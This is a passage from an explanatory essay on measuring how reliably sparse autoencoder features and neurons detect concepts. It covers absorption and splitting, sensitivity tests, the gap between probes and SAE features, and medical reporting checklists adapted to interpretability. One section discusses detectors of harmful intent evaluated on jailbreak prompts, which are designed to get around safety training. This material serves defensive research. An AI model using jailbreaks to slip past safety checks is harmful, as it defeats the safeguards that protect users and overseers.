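A probe set without look-alikes hides false alarms. SAE features also miss cases where their concept is present, which is harder to notice. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that randomly chosen features scored significantly higher than randomly chosen neurons on what medicine calls PPV. That comparison can't reveal misses, and neither can a list of top-activating examples, but the way researchers train SAEs gives a reason to expect them.

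### From one feature to several

A larger SAE often divides a concept that a smaller one covers with a single feature, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of a "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with one million features. It became two features in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million.

Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find and describe. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each has low sensitivity for "starts with the letter L", but an accurate description of either would mention the case. Splitting is a bigger problem when no general feature remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)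 describes how a feature for punctuation marks may split into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some inputs that have the concept, where a narrower feature is active instead. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when an SAE uses fewer features.

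### Mathematics without algebra

Suppose a layer represents mathematics by a direction m and algebra by a direction a, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text on geometry gives the activations x = m. A text on algebra is also about mathematics, so it gives x = m + a. An SAE with two features can rebuild both texts perfectly in either of two ways:

| | General feature intact | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
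| Direction of the "mathematics" feature | m | m |
| Direction of the "algebra" feature | a | (m + a)/√2 |
| Values on a geometry text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on an algebra text | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Total on an algebra text | 2 | 1.41 |

Neither arrangement makes any error, so they differ only in the penalty. The penalty on the total size of the feature values is lower with absorption, at 1.41 instead of 2. Absorption would also have the advantage in an SAE that limits the number of active features, because an algebra text would need one feature instead of two. The encoder can easily produce this pattern if the mathematics feature has weights m − a and no constant. Its value is then (m − a) · m = 1 on geometry and (m − a) · (m + a) = 1 − 1 = 0 on algebra.

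For example, a set of 10,000 texts might include 100 about mathematics, 30 of them about algebra. The mathematics feature is active on the other 70 mathematics texts and on nothing else. Its PPV is 1 and its false-positive rate is zero, but its sensitivity is only 0.70. Every text that activates it is about mathematics, so someone reading those texts would suspect a problem only if they noticed that none were about algebra.

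Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect by training a small SAE on artificial activations made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. They then changed the data so that one direction, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common direction stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore fired on 20 of every 25 inputs that contained its direction, a sensitivity of 0.80, with no false alarms.

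*Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* shows that absorption can happen even when the narrower concept does not always come with the general one, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Sometimes the general feature stays weakly active instead of falling to zero. Such a case counts as a hit at a threshold of zero but may be a miss at a higher one.

### A feature for words that start with S

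Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a concept with an exact reference standard, the first letter of a token. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for it. Feature 6510 in one of these SAEs seems to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active there instead.

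The model evidently relies on feature 1085 for the first letter of "short". When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model's score for the answer "S", relative to other letters, fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. When they removed only the part of feature 1085 that lies along a probe's direction for "starts with S", the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect.

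Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. First-letter features tended to have a high PPV and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features, and a low PPV and high sensitivity in SAEs with many. No SAE matched an ordinary linear probe. The researchers consider their absorption rates an underestimate because they counted a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

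When a feature misses a case because of absorption, other features in the SAE still cover it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on seven of ten cases while other features cover the remaining three, and it argues that those three are not pure false negatives. That is reasonable for assessing what information the SAE preserves. As a detector of the concept, however, this one feature misses three of the ten cases, so its sensitivity is 0.70.

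### Writing new texts to test a feature

First letters are easy to label, but most features have no such rule for when they should activate. If researchers test a feature with texts that fit its description, a miss could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the description is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid using descriptions. They collect the ten short passages that activate a feature most strongly, plus five others chosen with a preference for higher activations. They give these 15 passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

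Of 10,000 features drawn from the roughly one million in a Gemma Scope SAE, only 2,061 passed two filters. A feature had to have at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and at least 90% of those passages had to still activate it when cut down to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.

Most of these features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. Chance can't explain these results, even though each feature was tested on only ten texts. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of this size, and the texts were independent, one would expect about ten features at 0.5 or below and none at 0.2 or below. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability rating was only 0.24, so a good rating is weak evidence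 that a feature misses few cases.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the generated texts failed to activate their features because the language model had written poor imitations. They showed human annotators 102 texts, each next to real activating examples, without revealing where the text came from. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. With only 24 activating texts, the comparison could miss a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, but it rules out irrelevant texts as the cause of most of the failures.

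The filters may favour simple features. A feature that needs more than ten tokens of earlier context will often fail the second filter. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, this filter excluded 36% of features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of that increase is legitimate, because a short generated text is an unfair test of a feature that needs a long context, but the high averages apply only to the features that passed.

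The test also can't detect every kind of miss. If a mathematics feature is never active on algebra, its 15 examples won't include any, and the language model probably won't write any either. The feature could score 1.0 despite missing 30% of mathematical texts. Tian and colleagues intend this. They want to measure sensitivity as if they had a perfect description of the feature, "but nothing broader". A researcher who calls the feature "mathematics" therefore claims more than the score supports. The method also doesn't measure false positives, so a feature active on every text would score 1.0 too.

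### What happens as SAEs get wider

Larger SAEs can look better by other measures. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 50 units with the highest average activation for each concept in a dataset and measured how much these sets overlapped. In all five datasets, the sets overlapped less for an SAE with 65,000 features than for one with 16,000. This suggests that features become more specialised as SAEs grow.

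Tian and colleagues report that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features were active, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. Filters excluded 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages cover a smaller share of the features in the larger SAEs.

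Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, question whether width itself is responsible. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input, on GPT-2 at every combination of three widths and three values of k. They then measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.65 at k = 32 to 0.50 at k = 128, but varied by only about 0.02 across the three widths.

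This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. The choice of positive cases probably explains part of the difference. Raising k adds features that are just above the cut-off, and a small change of wording can push them below it. In Huang and Jiang's data, the features closest to the cut-off disappeared in 94% of paraphrases and those farthest from it in 0.6%. Tian and colleagues started mostly from strong activations, which are the easy positives. The studies also used different models, SAE designs and widths, and the GPT-2 study tested features on activations averaged over a whole text. Some of its misses may be correct, since a feature that detects a particular word should be inactive if the paraphrase drops that word.

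Changes to training can reduce missed cases. Huang and Jiang's team added a penalty that keeps the features active on a text ranked above competing features on a paraphrase of it. For GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts from 0.47 to 0.56, but it brought no gain for a larger Gemma model. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption by disrupting word co-occurrence patterns in the training text.

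### Low sensitivity as a sign of a narrower concept

Researchers had seen single neurons with high PPV and low sensitivity before they widely applied SAEs to language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that predict any of more than 100 labelled concepts. They read high PPV with low sensitivity as a hint that a neuron represents something narrower than the label. For example, a neuron for French nouns would rarely be active outside French text but would miss every French verb. In the largest model, they found a neuron that was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other types. They read low PPV with high sensitivity as a sign that the neuron represents a broader concept or several unrelated ones.

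This was a sensible rule for choosing what to examine next, and it corrects the assumption that a network divides language into the same categories as a grammar book. But absorption produces the same two numbers even when the feature doesn't match a natural narrower concept. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" describes feature 6510 better than "starts with S" does, but nobody would have proposed that description in advance. Researchers have to look at the misses to tell the two situations apart. If the misses form a recognisable category, such as passive verbs, the description needs narrowing, but if they are scattered exceptions that other features cover, absorption is more likely.

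### Combining features

If several features share a concept, a researcher can count an input as positive when any of them is active. Doctors do the same when they order two tests for a dangerous disease and follow up if either is positive. This raises sensitivity but also increases false positives.

In a variation on the earlier example of 100 mathematical texts among 10,000, ten very narrow features have each absorbed one more text, so the mathematics feature is now active on only 60. Each feature is also active on ten texts unrelated to mathematics, and these ten are different for each feature.

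| Features combined | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.86 |
| Mathematics or algebra | 90 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 0.82 |
| These two or any of the ten narrow features | 100 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 0.45 |

Adding the algebra feature is clearly worthwhile, since it finds 30 more texts and adds ten false alarms. The narrow features together find another ten texts but add 100 false alarms. Absorption by features for individual words, as with "short", leads to the unfavourable result in the last row, because each of these features recovers few cases. To confirm a diagnosis, doctors also use the opposite rule, which requires both tests to be positive. That rule would be useless here, because the mathematics and algebra features are never active on the same mathematical text.

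Adding several units' activations can work better than counting any activity as positive. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that were each active on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed, presumably because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron. But choosing units and weights usually requires labelled examples, which could also be used to fit an ordinary probe to all of the layer's activations.

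### One feature, twenty features or a linear probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these options for detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The team tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that were not in the detectors' training data.

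The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new kinds. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. The team had expected the reverse because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

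Combining more features would not have removed the gap entirely. The team trained one probe on the real activations and another on the original SAE's reconstruction of them from all its features. The second probe's AUROC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower, so some of the relevant information was missing from the reconstruction or harder to use there. Probes also scored higher on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, with an average F1 of 0.974 against about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The probes had the advantage of labels, which SAEs don't use in training.

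The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test how well SAEs break activations down, and that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. Marks has a good point about SAEs in general, since they have uses other than classification. But the existence of the gap matters more than its cause when judging whether a feature detects harmful intent.

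The probe's near-perfect score also calls for some caution. Schwarz's probes scored similarly on broad data but flagged most of the harmless requests in matched pairs, a test the DeepMind team did not run. The SAE also contributed to the probe's success. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the rest. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Smith and colleagues think the linear probe would probably have learned these differences too if they had been left in.

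## What reporting standards require and what papers report

To judge a near-perfect score, a reader needs to know which inputs the researchers tested, who labelled them and how they set the threshold. Medical papers have often left out these details, so medical researchers have developed two kinds of guideline. Authors use reporting checklists to decide what to include, and reviewers use appraisal tools to decide how far to trust a result.

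### STARD, STARD-AI and QUADAS-3

The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) first appeared in two dozen journals in 2003. The 2015 version lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain, from how investigators recruited patients to the counts in the two-by-two table. The developers chose items that help readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply to their own patients.

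Bossuyt and colleagues added several items in 2015 to make it harder to oversell a result. These items require authors to state their hypothesis, because without one they can interpret almost any outcome favourably. Authors must also describe the intended use of the test, so that readers can work out what the accuracy figures imply, and explain how they determined the sample size. They must say where to find the study's registration and protocol, so that readers can check whether the investigators dropped a planned analysis without saying so.

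*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the list to medical tests that rely on AI. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which produced 18 new or modified items. The full list, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, has 40 numbered items, or 48 entries if each part of a multi-part item is counted separately. Many of the additions concern data. Authors should state where the dataset came from, who annotated it and with what experience, and how they trained and tested the system. They should also state whether the condition is distributed in the data as it would be among the intended patients, which had no separate entry in the 2015 list.

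Reviewers use QUADAS to appraise published studies. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the current version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers first write down their question and describe an ideal trial that would answer it. They then judge each study's risk of bias under four headings, which the University of Bristol lists as participants, index test, target condition and analysis. For the first three, they also judge whether the study applies to their question.

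In QUADAS-3, reviewers rate each accuracy estimate separately, whereas in the previous version they rated the study as a whole. Separate ratings suit research on units because, if a researcher labels only the inputs above threshold, the PPV may be sound while the sensitivity is worthless, and a single rating would hide the difference.

### A fully reported study can still be biased

Suppose a picture library wants to use a unit to find its photographs of butterflies, and a researcher tests the unit and publishes the results. The table compares this study with an ideal trial under the four QUADAS-3 headings.

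| Heading | Ideal trial | What the researcher did | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of the library's photographs | Used 500 generated pictures of butterflies and 500 random photographs from the library | Generated butterflies tend to be large and obvious |
| Index test | A threshold fixed beforehand | Chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J on the same 1,000 pictures | Accuracy looks too good |
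| Target condition | Two people examine every photograph without seeing the activations | Took the generator's prompts as labels and assumed that the random photographs had no butterflies | Some labels are wrong |
| Analysis | Every photograph counts | Dropped 60 pictures with activations close to the threshold | The dropped pictures probably include many of the errors |

The researcher could describe all of this openly and satisfy every item in STARD. The accuracy figures would still be too high, but a careful reader would know why. Without the description, the reader would see only the high sensitivity and specificity. Conversely, researchers sometimes run a sound study but describe it too briefly for readers to tell that it is sound.

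In *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, Hung, Su and colleagues (2026) applied QUADAS-3 to 12 studies of a test that checks for infection after brain surgery by measuring a protein in the fluid around the brain. They rated six studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the investigators had selected infected and uninfected patients separately. They rated five at low risk and had too little information to judge the other. A study at high risk under any one heading was rated high risk overall.

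Such ratings depend on the reviewers' judgment. Hung and colleagues gave all 12 studies a low risk of bias for the index test because the laboratories had used standardised assays. But the ten studies that reported a cut-off used values ranging from 15 to 92.5 ng/mL. A standardised assay does not show that investigators fixed the cut-off before seeing the results, and choosing it afterwards can noticeably inflate sensitivity in a small study, as the simulations with the depression questionnaire showed.

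### Eleven items for a study of a unit

Nineteen of the 48 STARD-AI entries cover the steps that matter most for a detection claim. The table groups them into eleven items and translates each one.

| Item | STARD-AI number | In a medical study | In a study of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3 | What the test is for and where it fits into care | Who will use the unit, on which inputs, and what happens after a positive result |
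| Sampling | 7–11 | Who was eligible, where and when, and whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Where the inputs came from, and the rules for including and excluding them |
| Labellers | 12 | Who annotated the data, with what experience | Which people or which model labelled the inputs |
| Threshold | 15c | The cut-off, the reason for it, and whether investigators set it in advance | The same, in units of activation |
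| Reference standard | 16a–c | How investigators established the disease, and why they chose that method | The definition of the concept, the instructions to labellers and the rule for borderline cases |
| Blinding | 17a–b | Whether those who read one test knew the result of the other | Whether labellers could see activations, and whether anyone saw the labels before setting the threshold |
| Sample size | 22 | The intended number of patients and the reason for it | The intended number of inputs with and without the concept |
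| Spectrum | 26a–b | How severe the disease was, and what the other patients had instead | How obvious the positives are, and how many negatives resemble the concept |
| Base rate | 28 | Whether the data reflect the intended patients | The share of inputs with the concept in the probe set and in use |
| Two-by-two counts | 30 | Test results against the reference standard | All four counts, and whether they refer to tokens, passages or documents |
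| Confidence intervals | 31 | The precision of each estimate | The same, with linked inputs counted as one case |

Blinding works slightly differently for a unit because the network computes the same activation whatever the input's label is. The risk of bias comes from the people who word the unit's description, set its threshold or label its inputs.

Researchers can plan the sample size with a standard formula. To estimate a proportion that they expect to be about p, with a 95% margin of error of d on either side, they need roughly

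n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases. If they expect a sensitivity of 0.80 and can accept a margin of ten percentage points, they need 62 inputs with the concept. Halving the margin to five points raises this to 246. For a concept found in one input in 10,000, even the 62 would require a random sample of about 620,000 inputs.

Other checklist items have little use here. Medical authors report adverse events, but running a network on a photograph harms no one, although labeling violent or abusive material can harm the people who do it. Medical authors also report the time between the test and the reference standard, because a patient's condition may change in between. This interval doesn't matter for a photograph, which stays the same, but it does matter when the concept is a state of the model itself, such as evaluation awareness.

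Where a diagnostic accuracy study would give the manufacturer and model of a scanner, a paper on a concept-detecting unit should give the exact version of the network, the layer and the unit, because updating the network can shift every activation relative to a fixed threshold. The requirements for registration and a public protocol apply unchanged. For neurons and SAE features, authors should also state how many units and descriptions they tried before choosing the one they report.

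### Three studies marked against the list

To make the list easier to judge, the next table applies it to three papers. Earlier sections discussed two of them, Tian and colleagues' test of SAE features on newly generated texts and Schwarz's test of harmful-request probes on matched pairs.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) used SAE features to study 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They trained a small language model on the novels and then trained one SAE on each of its eight layers. To find out which themes the features represented, they compiled 665 short prompts and labelled them with eleven concepts, such as family, marriage, wealth and duty. A prompt can have several labels. "His wife", for instance, is labelled marriage, female and male.

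For each feature and concept, Mahran and Simbeck calculated how often the feature was active on prompts with the concept and on prompts without it. They subtracted the second rate from the first to get ΔP. In medical terms, the two rates are the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and ΔP is Youden's J. They kept only pairs with a positive ΔP and ranked each feature's concepts by average precision.

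| Item | Tian and colleagues | Mahran and Simbeck | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Partly | Reported | Reported |
| Sampling | Reported | Partly | Reported |
| Labellers | Partly | Not | Reported |
| Threshold | Partly | Partly | Reported |
| Reference standard | Reported | Partly | Reported |
| Blinding | Reported | Not | Reported |
| Sample size | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Spectrum | Partly | Partly | Reported |
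| Base rate | Not | Not | Partly |
| Two-by-two counts | Not | Not | Reported |
| Confidence intervals | Partly | Not | Reported |

None of these researchers set out to follow a medical checklist, and their aims differed. Schwarz wanted to know whether a probe could serve as a safety gate, which is close to a diagnostic question. Mahran and Simbeck wanted to learn about the novels. Tian and colleagues were developing a measure of feature quality. They explain what the measure is for but state no use for the thousands of features they tested, hence the rating "partly".

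**Sampling and labels.** Tian and colleagues describe their sampling in enough detail for others to repeat it. They name the text collections, say how many features they filtered out of each SAE and print the prompt that generated the new texts. Mahran and Simbeck describe their prompts as curated and balanced across concepts, but don't explain how they wrote or selected them. They mention that human annotation is subjective, but don't say who the annotators were. Tian and colleagues don't say how many annotators they had either, but their list of contributions shows that at least one was an author. These annotators did not know whether a text had activated the feature, so the study still fully meets the standard for blinding.

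Schwarz publishes a rubric for deciding whether a request is harmful, and states that the first review of the 70 main pairs was done without knowing the results or which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

**Thresholds.** Schwarz's rule is the most exact of the three: it states which percentile sets the threshold, gives the threshold's value for each model, and counts a score equal to the threshold as harmless. Tian and colleagues define a feature's frequency by nonzero activations. They presumably apply the same threshold to the generated texts, but they don't discuss the choice.

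Mahran and Simbeck kept features that had an activation above 5.0 and "fired" on 5 to 150 prompts. They don't specify whether "fired" means any activation above zero or only one above 5.0, and the same feature's sensitivity could differ greatly between the two definitions.

**Sample size and spectrum.** All three papers give the number of inputs, but none rates higher than "partly" for sample size. Schwarz's description of the datasets includes no calculation to support the choice of 70 pairs. Tian and colleagues measured how varied their generated texts were, which helps describe the positives, but their main test had no negatives. Mahran and Simbeck designed their prompts to activate the themes reliably, and acknowledge that society, class and scandal were hard to capture in a short prompt. This suggests that most positives were easy, but it doesn't show how accuracy varied with difficulty.

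The rating of "not" for Tian and colleagues under base rate is harsh, because they measured only sensitivity. Schwarz is rated "partly" because half of the pairs in that study are harmful by design.

The missing counts matter most in *GPT and Prejudice*, because Mahran and Simbeck had calculated the relevant rates but left them out of their tables. The tables instead give average precision and a score for how far each feature's best concept is ahead of its second best. Their strongest feature has an average precision of 0.74 for "male". An uninformative feature would score about the same as the share of prompts labelled "male", which the paper doesn't give. A score of 0.74 is more than seven times chance if that share is 10%, but less than twice chance if it is 40%.

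Requiring a positive ΔP is also a weak test. A feature that is active on random prompts has roughly an even chance of a positive ΔP for any one concept, so with eleven concepts it will almost certainly pass for at least one. Mahran and Simbeck call the features that pass "genuine detectors". Some of them may be, but readers can't tell which without the rates. The code and data are public, so readers could recover the rates by rerunning the analysis.

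**Precision.** Schwarz gives an interval of 92.3% to 100% for the Llama probe's false-positive rate on the pairs. For other measures, Schwarz calculated intervals by resampling whole pairs, so that two related requests didn't count as independent evidence. Schwarz gives no interval for the worst result among ten categories of seven requests each, and warns that this figure is a selected maximum.

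Tian and colleagues give p-values for their correlations, but in the text they report proportions such as 82 of 1,347 without confidence intervals. Mahran and Simbeck give no intervals, although they kept features that were active on as few as five prompts. If a feature was active on five prompts and all five had the concept, its PPV would be 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 100%.

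### Papers with other aims

In their older work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report their labelling more fully than their thresholds. They give the scoring model, its rubric and the approximate number of examples, but no cut-off for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They also report no results for inactive inputs, so that row of the two-by-two table is empty.

Kramár and colleagues were preparing probes for use in Gemini, so their paper is clear about intended use and spectrum. They report error rates separately for each kind of input and explain how they weighted those rates when choosing thresholds.

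Some studies of units don't claim that a unit detects a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues, for example, compared SAEs by the overlap between their sets of most active features. This measure has no threshold, so there are no hits or misses to count. It would be unfair to fault such a comparison for lacking a two-by-two table, but it also isn't evidence that a particular feature detects its concept.

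These six papers illustrate how to use the list. They were chosen for variety, so they can't show how often interpretability papers in general omit an item, and another reader might change several of the marks. Even in medicine, where the items have official explanations, raters disagree. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, an audit of 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, reports a kappa of 0.54 between raters, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement.

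### How well medical papers follow their own lists

Medical researchers have had STARD for more than two decades and still leave out much of what it covers. The 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of its 30 items, ranging from about 14 to about 26. Only five mentioned following STARD.

Reporting in medical AI research has similar gaps. For *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (2022), McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor searched 3,488 abstracts from two pathology conferences and found 51 that described the accuracy of an AI system. They checked these against a shorter STARD list for abstracts, whose eleven items overlap only partly with the eleven above. The average abstract included 5.8 of the items on the shorter list, and none included more than nine.

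| Information | Abstracts that included it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| At least one measure of accuracy | 51 |
| Index test and reference standard | 35 |
| Number of participants with and without the condition | 28 |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 20 |
| Eligibility criteria and setting | 9 |
| Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | 8 |
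| Accuracy with its precision, such as a confidence interval | 8 |
| Registration | 0 |

All eleven items on the shorter list fit into an abstract of the usual 200 to 300 words, as its developers had shown. Limited space makes some omissions understandable, but leaving out the confidence interval saves only a few words.

Two other findings from the pathology abstracts will be familiar to readers of interpretability papers. The 51 abstracts used 30 different measures of performance, and the most common was plain accuracy, despite its weakness for rare conditions. They also differed in how they counted their data. Some gave the number of patients, others the number of biopsies, slides or small patches of slides, and six gave no number. One study had 55,000 patches from 50 cases. The number of patches, like the number of tokens from the same passage, is a poor guide to how well the result would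 hold for new cases.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

Several studies have compared papers published before and after the first STARD list. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 reported items per paper (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). The original list had 25 items, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, so the gain is small. STARD may not account for all of it, because reporting could have improved over those years anyway.

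McGenity and colleagues also describe a 2017 study of radiology papers, which found better reporting in journals that had adopted STARD. This suggests that adopting the guideline improves reporting, but journals that adopt it may also attract more careful authors or employ stricter editors. Neither of the two pathology conferences appears to have required the list for abstracts, so their low scores show how authors report without a requirement and are weak evidence about what a requirement would achieve.

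Filling in a checklist doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. A preprint about a test that uses acoustic features comes with a STARD-AI checklist, on which the researchers were supposed to note where each item appears in the paper. They left 9 of the 48 entries blank, including those for sample size, bias and fairness, the study protocol, and the availability of data and code. The blanks are still useful, because a reader can see within a minute what is missing. Without a checklist, the reader would have to search the whole paper to find out.

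### A reporting form for one unit

Most interpretability papers have no room for a 40-item checklist, especially if they discuss many units. But a paper that presents one unit as a detector could fit the eleven items into a table like this one, which continues the invented example of the butterfly unit, with 1,000 photographs and a threshold of 20.

| Item | Entry for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
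| Unit and description | Neuron 212, layer 6, version 1.3 of the classifier. Chosen from 4,096 neurons, using photographs from May |
| Intended use | To find butterfly photographs on a nature-recording website. Volunteers check every positive |
| Sampling | The first photograph from each of 1,000 consecutive users in July. No exclusions |
| Labellers | Two trained volunteers. A third settled 12 disagreements |
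| Threshold | Above 20. Chosen on photographs from June for a false-positive rate of 5%, and fixed before the test |
| Reference standard | Any visible part of an adult butterfly. Moths, caterpillars and drawings don't count |
| Blinding | Labellers couldn't see activations |
| Sample size | Planned for about 100 butterflies, to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points |
| Spectrum | Detected 62 of 70 large butterflies and 18 of 30 small ones. Active on 30 of 50 moths and orange flowers, and on 15 of 850 other photographs |
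| Base rate | 10% in the July sample, about 2% over the whole year |
| Two-by-two counts, by photograph | 80 true positives, 45 false positives, 20 false negatives, 855 true negatives |
| Confidence intervals (95%) | Sensitivity 80% (71% to 87%). False-positive rate 5.0% (3.8% to 6.6%) |

The form has no entry for PPV because readers can calculate it for their own purposes. PPV is 64% in July, but at the yearly base rate of 2%, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give about 25%, so volunteers would reject about three out of every four photographs the unit found. They might reject a smaller share in winter if moths and orange flowers are also rarer then, but that can't be determined from a July sample.

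Readers who need to tell butterflies from moths can see from the spectrum entry that the unit would hardly help them.

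## Where the comparison with medical tests breaks down

Training adjusted neuron 212's weights to reduce the errors of the whole classifier, and a researcher noticed afterwards that the neuron responded to butterflies. The form, however, treats the neuron as if someone had built it to find butterflies. A critic could take this and several other differences between units and medical tests as a reason not to run accuracy studies on units at all.

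### Units that nobody designed as tests

A neuron that is often wrong would make a bad medical test, but it may still be useful to the network because later layers combine it with thousands of others. Suppose a network recognises ski resorts with the help of four units, each active on 70% of photographs of ski resorts and 30% of other photographs. Each unit has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, so someone who tested the units one at a time would dismiss them all. But if the units err independently, the activation of all four has a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30.

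Real networks seem to depend on units that would be poor detectors of a scene by themselves. In a study of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero (ablation) and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four, out of 512 in the layer, lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. With only those 20 left in the layer, accuracy was still 77.7%. The snow unit alone would be a poor detector of ski resorts, since many other scenes have snow.

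An earlier study seemed to count against any interest in what single units detect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. They then ablated each unit and measured how much worse the network did on its test set. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Highly selective units were no more important than the rest, and the researchers warned that studying such units may be misleading.

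Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak relation with overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that is active on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy can't reveal this kind of role. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. These losses don't seem to be just luck. Some large losses would occur by luck among 365 classes, but so should equally large gains, and the gains were slight. Removing a more selective unit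 also tended to lower accuracy more in the class it affected worst.

The selectivity index doesn't measure accuracy. Gale and colleagues' bus channel has an index of 0.78, even though it is active on most photographs without a bus. A second comparison by Zhou and colleagues is therefore useful. They scored each unit by its highest intersection over union with a labelled visual concept. Units with higher scores also tended to do more damage to their worst-affected class, but the relation was weaker than for selectivity.

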